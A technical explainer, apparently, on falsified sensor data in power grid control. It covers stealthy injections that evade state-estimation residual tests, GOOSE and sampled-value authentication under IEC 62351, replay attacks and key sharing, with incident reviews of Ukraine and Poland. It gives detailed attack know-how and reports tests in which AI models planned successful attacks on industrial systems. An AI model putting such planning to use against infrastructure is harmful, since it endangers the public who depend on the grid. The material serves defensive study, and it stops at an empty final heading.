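# Sensor authentication and cross-checking between AI models in power grid control

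## How grid controllers get their measurements and how false ones pass

A power grid has to balance generation against consumption from second to second, and the people and programs that do this rely on measurements because they cannot observe the grid directly. Sensors in substations, where lines meet and voltages change, report voltages, currents, power flows and switch positions. Software combines these reports into an estimate of the whole grid's state, which operators, automatic controllers and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models act on. False data injection means altering the measurements so that an operator or controller accepts a false state of the grid. An attacker can use it to cause a harmful decision without sending any commands.

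Engineers can combine two main defences against false measurements. Cryptographic authentication adds a tag to each message that only someone with the right key can produce, so the receiver can confirm that the measurement came unaltered from a key holder. Cross-checking compares the outputs of two or more AI models before the grid acts on any of them. Whether either defence can catch a false reading depends on where it enters the route that measurements travel.

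### The path of one reading

The current in a high-voltage line may reach a thousand amperes or more, too much for electronic devices to handle, so an instrument transformer produces a small copy of it, usually 1 or 5 amperes at full load. In older substations, copper wires carry that copy straight to the devices that need it. In a digital substation, the wires end at a merging unit, which turns the analogue signal into digital samples and sends them over the local network in a continuous stream called sampled values. A common rate is 80 samples per cycle of the alternating current, which on a 50 Hz grid is 4,000 a second, or one every 250 microseconds.

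The protection relay has the tightest time limit of any user of the stream. It detects faults from current and voltage measurements and orders circuit breakers to open. It sends the order as a GOOSE message, a fast type of substation message used for event reports and trip commands. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication inside substations, allows about 3 milliseconds for a trip message to pass from one device to another, including any time spent on authentication. The relay commonly needs around one cycle (20 milliseconds at 50 Hz) to recognise a fault, and the breaker needs another two or three to interrupt the current. A fault on a transmission line is therefore usually cleared within about a tenth of a second, without human involvement.

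The same reading also leaves the substation by slower routes. The older route is SCADA, the system that collects measurements from the field and sends commands from the control centre. In the substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) gathers readings from relays and meters, and the control centre typically collects them every 2 to 10 seconds. The industrial security company Dragos explains in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that control centres also use RTUs to open and close breakers, so the RTU that reports a breaker's position can often change it too.

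A measurement can pass through a good deal of other equipment along the way. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which Poland's national computer emergency team published in January 2026, lists the equipment at the point where a typical Polish wind or solar farm connects to the grid. Besides the RTU and the protection relays, there are serial device servers, which link older serial wiring to the modern network; a cellular router that connects to the distribution operator's SCADA; and a combined firewall and remote-access gateway. Someone could change a measurement or stop it from arriving at any of these devices.

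The newer route starts at a phasor measurement unit (PMU), a sensor that reports time-stamped voltage and current angles, usually 25 to 60 times a second. An angle is useful only when compared with angles measured elsewhere at the same instant, so every PMU needs a precise clock. Most get the time from navigation satellites. The data normally reach the control centre within a fraction of a second.

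At the control centre, a program called a state estimator computes the voltages and angles across the grid that best fit all the measurements, typically every one to five minutes. Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, traces how the estimate feeds contingency analysis, the calculation of whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a generator. The result determines whether operators carry on as normal or take preventive action, and a grid already in trouble goes to emergency or restorative control. Some controllers don't use the estimator. Automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady, normally uses SCADA readings directly.

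An AI controller can sit at any of these points, and it has the same time limit as whatever it replaces or advises. A model that recommends how to dispatch generators has minutes, while one that damps oscillations using PMU data would have a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to consult another model. The figures above are typical engineering values, and utilities differ considerably on the slower ones.

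### What AI does in grid control in 2026

AI in grid control rooms mostly advises the operators, who still make the decisions. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes machine-learning systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that could give its operators real-time insights and recommendations, as well as uses in forecasting and planning. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents two more specific tools. eGridGPT is a language model for grid operation, and SEA-IT (the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool) applies an AI model running on the organisation's own premises to control-room alarms. Choi says the AI assists operators with guidance, automates repetitive work and puts raw data in context.

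OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel at which the California grid operator, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and others discussed field experience with generative AI and with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The page is evidence that operators are trying these systems, but because OATI sells grid software, it is weaker evidence of how much authority operators give them.

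Some parts of power grids have run without human approval for decades. Protection relays trip breakers and automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants, but both follow fixed rules that engineers can write down and inspect. Learned models have come closest to this kind of direct control at single plants. Tesla's Autobidder software, for instance, bids batteries into electricity markets and decides when they charge and discharge. For the grid as a whole, Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (September 2026) still described direct control as a prospect, saying that as the technology advances, some AI systems "may even be able to modify grid operations". The expert, Saman Zonouz, runs a laboratory that has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems.

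False data probably still matters when AI only advises, because the operator who weighs the recommendation is usually looking at the same readings that went into it. If those readings are false, the advice will still match what is on the screen. Human review adds time, and perhaps a memory of what the grid normally looks like on a winter morning, but no new measurement.

### State estimation and the residual test

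Grid operators have never fully trusted raw readings, because meters drift and communication links fail. The standard remedy is to install more meters than necessary and estimate the state of the grid that best fits all the readings.

The state consists of the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus, a bus being a node where lines, generators and loads connect. Given the state and the properties of the lines, every power flow follows. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, work with the simplified linear version that engineers call the DC model. It ignores reactive power and leaves only the angles to find:

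z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of measurement errors. The m-by-n matrix H gives the reading each meter would show for any set of angles. H depends on which lines are connected and on their impedances, so it stays constant until somebody switches a line or otherwise alters the network.

The usual method of solving for x is weighted least squares. The estimator picks the x̂ that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, after dividing each meter's squared error by that meter's variance σ², so that accurate meters count for more. With W as the diagonal matrix of the values 1/σ², the solution is

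x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the meter readings and the readings expected if the estimated state were right. The residual test raises an alarm when the size of this difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ by choosing a false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases that the test wrongly flags. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual (with each error scaled by its σ) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can use this distribution to find the threshold that ordinary noise would exceed only, say, 5 per cent of the time. With m = n there are no spare measurements, so the fit is always perfect and the test cannot detect errors.

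After an alarm, the traditional next step is to discard the measurement with the largest normalised residual and fit again. This works well for unrelated faults. Correlated bad readings can make a good meter look like the worst one, so power engineers developed more elaborate identification methods from the 1980s on. Liu and colleagues noticed that all of these methods still began only after a large residual, so they would not look for bad readings that kept the residual small.

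### A stealthy injection on three buses

A grid of three buses, each joined to the other two, is enough to see how the test fails. Give every line a reactance of 1, so that the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. Take bus 1 as the reference, with angle zero. The three flows are then

P12 = −θ2, P13 = −θ3, P23 = θ2 − θ3

and the rows of H are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). There are three meters and two unknowns, which leaves one spare measurement. Put differently, any honest set of readings has to satisfy P13 = P12 + P23. Suppose the true readings are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), with power in relative units and angles in radians. They satisfy the relation, and the estimator finds θ2 = −0.1 and θ3 = −0.2.

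Now suppose someone raises P13 alone by 0.1. The three readings no longer fit any state. If the meters are equally accurate, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 0.033. The residual is √3 times that, about 0.058.

| Readings (P12, P13, P23) | Best-fitting angles (θ2, θ3) | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| True: (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.100, −0.200) | 0 |
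| P13 raised alone: (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.133, −0.267) | 0.058 |
| P13 and P23 raised: (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.100, −0.300) | 0 |

Whether a residual of 0.058 sets off the alarm depends on the meters' typical error, σ. If σ is 0.01, the scaled and squared residual is about 33, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the alarm goes off. If σ is 0.05, the figure is 1.3 and the crude falsification passes as noise. Even when the alarm goes off, the operator can't tell from the test which meter to distrust, because all three miss by the same amount.

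The third row is the real problem because the attacker has also raised P23 by 0.1, so the readings fit perfectly (0.3 = 0.1 + 0.2). They describe a possible but false state of the grid, in which θ3 is −0.3. An operator would conclude that bus 3 is drawing 0.5 when it is drawing 0.3, and that bus 2 is feeding 0.1 into the grid when it is feeding in nothing.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works in general. Call the attacker's changes a, so that the control centre receives z + a, and suppose a = Hc for some list of numbers c. In the example a is (0, 0.1, 0.1) and c is (0, −0.1). The estimator then returns x̂ + c, and the new residual is

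(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. If the honest readings passed, the altered ones pass too, for every threshold. Tightening τ only produces more false alarms. This is a stealthy injection: a false data injection whose altered values agree with one another, so the residual test does not react.

To go undetected in the three-bus grid, an attacker must change at least two meters, because any two of the three flows determine the third. Any two meters are enough. If the grid also has meters for the net power entering or leaving each bus, the same shift in θ3 changes five of the six readings, and the attacker would have to alter all five consistently. Extra meters therefore make the attack harder, though on a large grid perhaps less than one would hope. When Liu and colleagues simulated a standard 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to plant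 a chosen false value in one state variable needed to compromise only 10 meters in most cases.

They also acknowledged that the attacker must know H, which utilities usually do not publish, and must reach the right meters or their data before the estimator runs. Real grids are also not linear. In *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025) simulated a 39-bus system using equations that link generator motion to power flows, with PMUs as the sensors. They tested their injections against a chi-squared test like the one above and a detector that adds up small residuals over time. Injections that evaded detection and still obeyed the physics remained possible, but the coupling between generators and network significantly limited how far they could shift the estimate. A fuller model of the grid therefore limits these attacks, but stopping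 them entirely requires evidence other than the residual, such as the time patterns and separate data sources that some AI detectors use.

### Four attackers

The algebra is the same however the altered numbers get in, but the defences depend on the route, so it helps to separate four kinds of attacker.

The network attacker can read, change, delay, drop or insert messages somewhere between the sensor and the control centre, but has no secret keys and controls no device at either end. In the three-bus grid, this attacker would change P13 and P23 on their way to the estimator.

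The device attacker controls a legitimate device in the measurement chain, such as a merging unit or an RTU, or has copied its key. A false reading then carries a valid tag and looks exactly like a true one. Liu and colleagues' analysis covers both this attacker and the network attacker, since it requires only that someone alters the meters or their measurements before state estimation.

A physical attacker corrupts the signal at the sensor by tampering with the instrument transformer or its wiring. Because the signal is wrong before it is digitised, every digital device downstream works correctly but still passes on a false measurement.

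The clock attacker falsifies the time rather than the measurement. This gives a PMU the wrong angle, because the voltage's phase angle advances 18 degrees every millisecond on a 50 Hz grid. The shift of 0.1 radians at bus 3 in the example corresponds to a clock error of about 0.3 milliseconds. If the control centre calculated all three flows from PMU angles, this error would change both P13 and P23 and produce the stealthy readings in the last row of the table, even if the attacker didn't know H. If the PMUs also measured line currents, the control centre could check the calculated flows against them.

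The skill needed for these attacks is changing. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. The best American model with freely downloadable weights managed 5.2 per cent, and the best foreign one 36.2 per cent. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and scored only their plans, so the results are little evidence of how hard it is to obtain a grid's H matrix or get into a substation. They do weaken the case for relying on a shortage of people able to combine these steps into an attack.

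### Ukraine 2015, Kyiv 2016 and Poland 2025

The primary reports on the Ukrainian blackout of 23 December 2015 don't support some security vendors' description of it as a case of sensor spoofing. Intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reconstructs the events. The intruders had stolen legitimate credentials months before. On the day, they took over the operators' workstations and used the ordinary control screens to open breakers, taking at least 27 substations offline. They also wiped computers and ruined the converters that linked the control centres to substation equipment. The report explicitly attributes the outage to the misuse of the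 controls and says the loss of the operators' view "simply delayed restoration efforts".

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, also reports that several people outside the companies operated the breakers remotely. The US team relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence, although it found the accounts consistent with one another and with the documents it saw. Neither report describes a false measurement. Perfect authentication of every sensor in the three networks would not have stopped the attack, because the commands came from the operators' own screens.

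The Kyiv attack a year later, on 17 December 2016, is less clear-cut. It hit one transmission substation and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that hour, for a little over an hour. This time software issued the commands. *Industroyer* (2017), published by the antivirus firm ESET on WeLiveSecurity, describes four components of the malware, each built for a different communication standard, that could take direct control of switches and breakers. Dragos, which analysed the same malware under the name CRASHOVERRIDE, found that one component shut down the legitimate program that sent commands to the RTUs and took its place.

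Another component comes close to false data injection. According to Dragos, it could overwrite status values so that operators' screens would show open breakers as closed. Dragos had not obtained the component and was relying on ESET's analysis. It described the false display as a way to amplify the attack by confusing operators during recovery, while the outage itself was caused by commands to the breakers. In a later reassessment, Dragos argued that the outage was only preparation. The attackers had also tried and failed to disable protection relays, and Dragos thought they most likely aimed to cause physical destruction once the substation no longer had working protection. In such a plan, a false display would help the attackers, because operators who can't see the substation's true condition may switch equipment back on when they shouldn't.

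In Poland, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. At the farms, CERT Polska found, they loaded corrupted firmware onto some RTUs, deleted the files of others, and in two cases disabled protection relays. The distribution operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but generation carried on. CERT Polska describes no falsified readings. It does describe a missed use of authentication. Some of the RTUs could have checked a digital signature on new firmware before installing it, and nobody had switched the feature on. (A flaw in the feature would have let an attacker get round it anyway, until the manufacturer fixed it in a later version.)

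CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes an attack on a second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through the private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with substations. They stopped the plant's controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored operation quickly enough that no customer lost heat or power. Again, the harm came from commands, and the follow-up contains no sign of false measurements.

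In all three incidents, attackers who wanted to do damage attacked the controls or destroyed equipment, which is easier than injecting false data stealthily. That should lower estimates of how often false data injection happens, but not to zero, for two reasons from the Polish case. First, people who can replace an RTU's firmware are device attackers in the sense above, and with more preparation they might have made the RTUs report false readings instead of none. Second, the attack on the second plant nearly escaped notice even though a turbine had visibly stopped. The plant's staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers for the stoppage, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

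## Authenticating messages inside a substation

In their basic form, GOOSE and sampled values have no protection against falsification. A device sends each message to a group address on the substation's local network, and every device that subscribes to the stream receives it. To save time, the messages travel directly in Ethernet frames, without the internet layers where most security software works. Any device on the same network segment can therefore receive, replay or fabricate GOOSE messages, as *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) points out. A false status report might mislead a relay or the control centre, and a false trip command can open a breaker at once.

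The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addresses this in IEC 62351-6, a companion to its IEC 61850 standard. The current edition, *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2020), relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key can check the tag. This defends against the network attacker, who has no key.

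### What the sender adds and what the receiver checks

When a protection relay detects a fault and needs to send a trip command, it first builds an ordinary GOOSE message containing a type code, the identity of the stream, two counters and the command. It then computes an authentication tag from the secret key and every byte from the type code to the end of the data. The Ethernet addresses come before the type code, so the tag does not cover them.

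The relay attaches the tag in an extension at the end of the message. The extension also holds a number identifying the key the receiver should use, and an initialisation vector, a value that differs for every message. A byte near the front of the message, which was reserved in the original format, gives the length of the extension, as Hussain, Ustun and Kalam explain in *A Review of IEC 62351 Security Mechanisms for IEC 61850 Message Exchanges* (2019).

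The device at the breaker reads the extension, picks the right key and repeats the computation over the same bytes. If the resulting tag matches the one it received, the message goes on to the next check. If the tags differ, the device discards the message and raises an alert, and the breaker stays closed. The merging unit protects sampled values the same way, by adding a tag to every frame.

IEC recommends two families of MAC. HMAC-SHA256 builds on SHA-256, a hash function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, which change unpredictably when even one bit of the input changes. If H is the hash function, k the key and m the message, then

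tag = H((k ⊕ b) ‖ H((k ⊕ a) ‖ m))

where a and b are fixed, public bit patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. The outer hash prevents an attacker from adding bytes to a tagged message and deriving the new tag from the old one. A sender may cut the result to 128 or 80 bits to save space. Even then, someone who guessed 80-bit tags at 1,000 a second would need tens of trillions of years to try them all.

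AES-GMAC is usually faster because most of its work is multiplication. The sender cuts the message into n blocks of 128 bits, the last of which records the length, and computes

tag = (m₁hⁿ + m₂hⁿ⁻¹ + … + mₙh) + AESₖ(v)

in an arithmetic where every result also fits into 128 bits. Here h is a secret number derived from the key, v is the initialisation vector, and AESₖ(v) is v encrypted with the widely used AES cipher, which hides the sum in brackets. If a sender used the same v for two messages under one key, the hidden terms would cancel, and an attacker could work out h and forge tags. A device that restarts therefore needs either fresh values of v or a new key.

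Neither method encrypts the message, so an intruder on the substation network can read every measurement. IEC advises against encryption where an application needs a response within 3 milliseconds, and relies instead on keeping the traffic inside that network.

The 2020 edition also lets protected and unprotected messages share a network. Utilities need this because many older devices cannot handle the tags. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) lists this limitation among several practical obstacles. Engineers must therefore set each receiver to reject untagged messages on every stream that should have tags. Otherwise an attacker could get false messages accepted by leaving out the tag.

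### Why IEC gave up RSA signatures

The first edition, from 2007, required digital signatures. The sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so a receiver never holds a secret that would let it impersonate the sender. This was the more secure choice, but the devices were too slow to use signatures.

The 2007 text was also inconsistent. In *The Protection of Substation Communications*, Fuloria, Anderson and colleagues (2010) found that it first called for a MAC and then required the sender to sign the hash with RSA, the best-known signature method. They suspected that the drafters had switched from one to the other without editing the document thoroughly. Equipment makers concluded that signatures were intended.

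At the time, the sender and receiver together had 4 milliseconds to process a message. Fuloria and colleagues reported that a single RSA signature with a 1,024-bit key, the shortest they thought prudent, took 7 to 8 milliseconds on a 1.7 GHz Intel processor. Processors in substation equipment were considerably weaker. They also surveyed cryptographic chips and found only one that, according to its maker, could sign and verify within the limit. Using it would have meant paying to redesign devices and depending on a single supplier for a part under strict export control.

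Faster processors did not solve the problem. The 2019 review by Hussain and colleagues collects later measurements. A laptop processor took 0.94 milliseconds to sign with a 1,024-bit key and 3.56 milliseconds with a 2,048-bit key. A Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer that is perhaps closer to what a relay contains, needed more than 10 milliseconds even with the shorter key. The fastest RSA signature in the collection took 0.3 milliseconds on a server processor. That would be fast enough for GOOSE, but a merging unit that sends 4,000 frames a second has only 0.25 milliseconds for each.

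MACs are much faster to compute than digital signatures. In the same review, making a 128-bit AES-GMAC tag took 0.0055 milliseconds and checking it took 0.0069, while HMAC-SHA256 took roughly twice as long. In a simulated substation network, the total delay of a GOOSE message rose from 0.066 milliseconds without security to 0.087 with AES-GMAC and 0.103 with the longest HMAC tag. MACs also add fewer bytes, which matters on a busy network. A MAC increased the message from 159 bytes to between 193 and 215, whereas a 2,048-bit RSA signature alone takes up 256 bytes.

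Fuloria and colleagues argued for MACs on these grounds in 2010, and the IEC adopted them ten years later. With MACs, however, any device that can check a tag can also make one, so a valid tag shows only that some holder of the key sent the message.

### Replayed messages and sequence numbers

A tag stays valid as long as its key does. If an intruder records a genuine trip order on Monday and sends it again on Thursday, the receiver computes the same tag as before, so the check passes. To detect the replay, the receiver has to keep a record of what it has already received.

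GOOSE messages already carry two counters that can help a receiver detect replayed messages. The status number goes up by one at each event, such as a trip, and the sequence number counts the messages sent since then. Between events, the sender repeats its last state at a fixed interval, so the messages might run 5(40), 5(41), 5(42), with the status number first. When a fault occurs, the next message is 6(0). The sender repeats it quickly at first, then doubles the gap each time until it returns to the normal interval. A receiver that has reached 6(3) can therefore reject a recorded 5(0) as old.

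The status number can legitimately fall when a device restarts or when the counter passes its maximum of about 4.3 billion, because the counter then starts again from zero. A receiver that has heard nothing for too long also starts over. Because an intruder might exploit these exceptions, the receiver also compares the timestamp of a new event with its own clock and rejects the message if the gap is too large.

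*An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a replayed GOOSE message made a merging unit trip a breaker while the current in the line was normal. Software that compared the message counters detected the replay in under 0.5 milliseconds, but it could not have detected a forged message with the correct counter values.

Without authentication, an attacker can use the counters to make the receiver reject genuine messages. The 2019 review describes an attack in which a forged message carries a very high status number. The receiver accepts it as the latest event and then rejects genuine messages because their numbers are lower. A receiver should therefore update its stored counters only from messages whose tags it has verified.

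Buyers cannot assume that a product performs these functions well. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2022) sets out conformance tests for them, including replay protection, but states that passing does not imply any particular level of security. The tests show whether devices from different makers follow the same rules. The 2020 standard does not cover the performance of actual products, including their speed.

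### Four attacks on a test substation

Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, tried the MAC and the sequence rules separately and together on a test substation at Virginia Tech. A real-time simulator calculated the behaviour of the grid, and a physical merging unit digitised its signals for two industry-grade relays. A separate program added 128-bit AES-GMAC tags to one relay's GOOSE messages, and a simulated relay on a modest computer with 4 GB of memory checked them. Because the physical relays did no cryptography themselves, the results are good evidence about the method but weaker evidence about how fast a commercial relay would run it.

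The team mounted four attacks. In a replay attack, the attacker resent an old trip message unchanged. In a masquerade attack, the attacker altered a captured message to report a new event and gave it the counter values that the next genuine message would carry. In a flooding attack, the attacker sent 1,000 false messages a second on a network where genuine GOOSE traffic normally stays well below 100 a second. In the last attack, a network switch dropped genuine messages before they reached the receiver.

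| | MAC alone | Sequence rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Accepted | Stopped | Stopped |
| Masquerade | Stopped | Accepted | Stopped |
| Flood | Stopped | Not stopped; genuine messages lost | Stopped |
| Dropped messages | Not noticed | Noticed, not restored | Noticed, not restored |
| Average time per message | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Maximum time per message | 0.64 ms | 0.40 ms | 0.88 ms |

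The order of the checks mattered during the flood. Used alone, the sequence rules rejected the first false messages, but their counter tracking eventually failed and they began to discard genuine messages as well. When the MAC check came first, it stopped the false messages before they could disrupt the sequence check.

All the times fit the 3-millisecond limit. Herath and colleagues rely on earlier work for the time needed to make the tag and send the message across the network, which is well under 1 millisecond, so the total stays below 2 milliseconds even in the slowest case they measured. Cryptography probably accounts for very little of this. Checking an AES-GMAC tag took 0.0069 milliseconds in the 2019 review, about a fiftieth of the 0.38 milliseconds that Herath and colleagues measured, and most of the difference probably comes from passing each message through a simulated network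 and a controller program written in Python.

The software's speed limits how far this result applies. At 0.38 milliseconds a message, it could not keep up with even one stream of sampled values, where a new frame arrives every 0.25 milliseconds. If it handles messages one at a time, a flood of more than about 2,600 a second would also arrive faster than it could reject them. The MAC stopped the flood at the rate tested, and a faster implementation would raise that limit but not remove it.

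Nothing in the test restored the dropped messages. The MAC check had no tag to verify, and although the sequence rules detected the gap, the trip order was still missing. The quick burst of repeats after an event helps if only the first one or two messages disappear. If an attacker controls the switch, the messages need another route. Herath and colleagues suggest, but did not test, sending them over redundant network paths or having a central controller reroute the traffic.

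### The time budget for sampled values

For GOOSE, then, even slow software is fast enough. Sampled values are the harder case, and Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*, measured how hard. They used two Raspberry Pi computers, one acting as the merging unit and the other as the relay, and covered all eight sampling profiles in IEC 61869-9, the standard for digital instrument transformers. Besides HMAC and AES-GMAC they tested Chaskey-12, a MAC for small processors that needs only additions, rotations and bitwise operations on 32-bit words. They sped it up further through the settings of the compiler, without changing the algorithm. (The paper also proposes a way of setting up keys that should resist quantum computers.)

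Some profiles pack several sets of samples into one frame, which leaves more time between frames but gives the MAC more bytes to process. All times in the table are in microseconds. The total is for the optimised Chaskey-12 and runs from when the digital measurements are available until the protected frame reaches the Ethernet port.

| Samples per second | Sets per frame | Time between frames | HMAC | Optimised Chaskey-12 | Total sending delay |
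|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 250 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 72 |
| 4,800 | 1 | 208 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 72 |
| 5,760 | 1 | 174 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 72 |
| 4,800 | 2 | 417 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 84 |
| 14,400 | 6 | 417 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 126 |
| 15,360 | 8 | 521 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 152 |
| 12,800 | 8 | 625 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 152 |
| 96,000 | 1 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 72 |

Seven of the eight profiles fit, with at least half the time between frames to spare, and in these the choice of MAC hardly affects the sender. For a 120-byte input, the optimised Chaskey-12 is almost 19 times as fast as HMAC, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the 72-microsecond total. The rest is spent building the frame, inserting the tag and handing the frame to the network port. Using HMAC instead would raise the total to about 81 microseconds, still less than half of the 174 available in the tightest of the seven. A utility that wants to follow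 IEC 62351-6 could use AES-GMAC, which took 4.9 microseconds, with little effect on the total.

With the 96 kHz profile, a merging unit would miss the deadline even if computing the MAC took no time, because the other processing alone takes about seven times the 10.4 microseconds between frames. Faster hardware could change that. If it cut the other processing to 5 microseconds while the MAC times stayed the same, Chaskey-12 would fit comfortably, AES-GMAC would fit with half a microsecond to spare, and HMAC would not fit.

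Hussain and colleagues give no total delay for the receiving end, where the choice of MAC probably matters most. A relay that protects a busbar has to compare the currents in all the lines connected to it, so the relay may subscribe to many streams at once. Twenty streams at 4,800 frames a second make 96,000 frames a second. At the speeds measured on the Raspberry Pi, checking their tags would take 94 per cent of one processor core with HMAC, 47 per cent with AES-GMAC and 5 per cent with the optimised Chaskey-12. The relay's protection work would add to that load.

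These are averages over 100,000 runs on a computer tuned for steady timing. A protection engineer would also want to know how long the slowest run took, because a relay has to meet its deadline during a fault as well as on average. In Herath and colleagues' test, the slowest MAC check took about 70 per cent longer than the average.

### Tagging only the fields that change

Most of a sampled-values frame, including the stream name and configuration version, stays the same from one message to the next. Only the sample counter and the measurements change. Hussain and colleagues therefore adopt a shortcut from earlier work, in which the sender computes the tag over the counter and the measurements alone. The receiver first checks the tag to detect any change to the measurements, then compares the fixed fields with a stored copy of their expected values to detect any change to those.

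Leaving out the bytes that don't change would save little time on this hardware. A frame with four currents and four voltages has about 66 bytes that change, 2 for the counter and 8 for each measurement. The published timings use a 120-byte input, which looks more like a whole message, so they probably don't include this saving. The times grow by about 4 nanoseconds a byte for HMAC and 2.4 for the optimised Chaskey-12. At those rates, leaving out 54 bytes would save roughly 0.2 microseconds of HMAC's 9.8 and 0.13 of Chaskey-12's 0.5, neither of which is noticeable in a total of 72 microseconds.

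Unlike a tag over the whole message, this method requires the receiver to have a correct stored copy of the fixed fields and a rule for handling legitimate changes to them. The copy is safer if it comes from the substation's configuration files than from the first frame to arrive. For example, the field that shows whether the merging unit's clock is synchronised counts as fixed, but it changes when the unit loses its time signal. Without a rule for such changes, a receiver that discarded every frame with an unexpected value would lose the measurements as well.

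The tag does not cover the stream's name, so if two merging units shared a key, their tags would be interchangeable. An attacker could relabel one line's measurements as another's, and the frame would still pass both checks. Giving each stream its own key prevents this, as does including the name in the part of the frame that the tag covers.

The sample counter can't reliably expose replayed frames because it restarts every second, so the value in a recorded frame will be due again a second later. IEC 62351-6 therefore adds a timestamp to each frame, which is covered by a tag over the whole message. Hussain and colleagues do not list a timestamp among the fields they tag, and their experiments measured speed and memory rather than resistance to replay. Anyone who uses the shortcut would have to tag the timestamp too, or an attacker could put a new time on an old measurement.

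## Shared keys, source authentication and ageing cryptography

Every tag on a GOOSE message or a sampled-values frame depends on a secret group key that the sender and all its receivers hold. IEC 62351-9, the key-management part of the same series of standards, specifies how they obtain it. The utility runs a key distribution centre, a server that decides which devices may join each stream and sends them the key.

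### How a device gets its keys

When a utility commissions a new merging unit, engineers give it a private key and a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to this device. Hussain and colleagues describe the two phases that follow. In the first, the merging unit and the centre authenticate each other, usually with RSA or with elliptic curves, a newer kind of public-key cryptography with shorter keys, and establish a long-term key that only they hold. In the second, the centre uses this long-term key to protect the group key it sends to the merging unit. Each relay that subscribes to the stream gets the same group key, protected by the relay's own long-term key.

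The centre renews the group key from time to time by repeating only the second phase, so the slow public-key operations are rare. A new key cannot reach every device at the same instant, so each message includes a number identifying its key, and receivers need to hold both the old and the new key during the changeover. Renewal limits how long a stolen group key stays useful. It also lets the utility exclude a device it no longer trusts, by sending the next key only to the others.

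All this adds equipment that can fail. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* lists the certificate system and the need for several key distribution centres among the drawbacks. If no centre is reachable when a key expires, a relay must either keep using the old key or reject the measurements it receives, and engineers must choose which in advance. For protection, keeping the old key is probably better, because the key is most likely still secret and a relay without measurements cannot detect a fault.

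### A valid tag from the wrong device

When a merging unit sends its stream to five relays, all six devices hold the same key, so any of them can compute a valid tag for any frame. An attacker who controls one relay can send false current measurements that appear to come from the merging unit, and the other four relays will accept them.

The genuine frames would still arrive, and two frames with the same sample number should look suspicious. But in some substations, the devices form a ring and pass on each other's frames. A compromised relay in the ring has the key, so it can change a measurement, compute a new tag and forward the altered frame in place of the original, which a network switch without the key could not do.

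The damage an attacker can do by taking over a relay depends on how widely engineers share keys. If each stream has its own key, the relay can forge only the streams it subscribes to. But a busbar relay that compares the currents in twenty lines needs twenty keys, so whoever controls it can forge the measurements from all twenty.

One remedy is to give the merging unit a different key for each receiver and have it attach a separate tag for each one. At the speeds that Hussain and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi, twenty AES-GMAC tags would take about 98 microseconds and twenty HMAC tags about 196. Other processing takes 71 microseconds, so only AES-GMAC would fit into the 250 microseconds between frames. The extra network traffic would be a bigger problem than the processing time, because twenty tags of 16 bytes add 320 bytes to a message of about 120, and some streams have far more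 than twenty subscribers.

### Preparing the proof in advance

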